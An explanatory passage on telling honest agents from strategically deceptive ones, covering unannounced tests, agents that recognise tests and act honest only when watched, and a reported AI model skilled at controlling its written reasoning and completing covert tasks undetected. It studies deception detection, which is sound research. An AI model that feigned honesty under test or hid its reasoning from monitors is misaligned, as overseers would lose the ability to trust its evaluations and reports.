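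Unannounced tests force a deceptive agent to act as if it believed its false reports in every decision that might be a test, and the losses add up. Researchers can also compare announced tests with unannounced ones. An honest agent may take more care when it knows it is being tested, but that should reduce its errors in both directions. If only the errors that favour the agent disappear, extra care is a poor explanation.

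This works only if the agent can't recognise the tests. In the earlier example, 10% of agents are strategic and 20% of the others show a mismatch. If strategic agents spot most of the tests and also show a mismatch in only 20% of them, the probability that an agent is strategic stays at 10% however many tests are run. If they are careful enough to show a mismatch in only 5%, a mismatch becomes evidence that the agent isn't strategic and lowers the probability to under 3%.

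*Smarter models lie less* raises the possibility that a capable model might tell MASK's fictional scenarios from real ones and only pretend to be honest. Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But it also ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, the failure to find deception is less informative.

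An agent has no reason to keep pretending when it believes its choices are private, but the observer still needs a way to learn about those choices. The die-roll experiment avoids this problem by measuring how often a group lies, though it can't identify which individuals lied.

An agent that acts on its false report in private, at every stake and in every test, makes the same choices as an agent that believes the report. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as Sutter's recordings of teams discussing their plans or the internal activity of a language model. But to keep up the deception, the agent has to accept every losing bet that would be worth taking if its report were true, so it will do this only if the deception is worth more to it than those losses.
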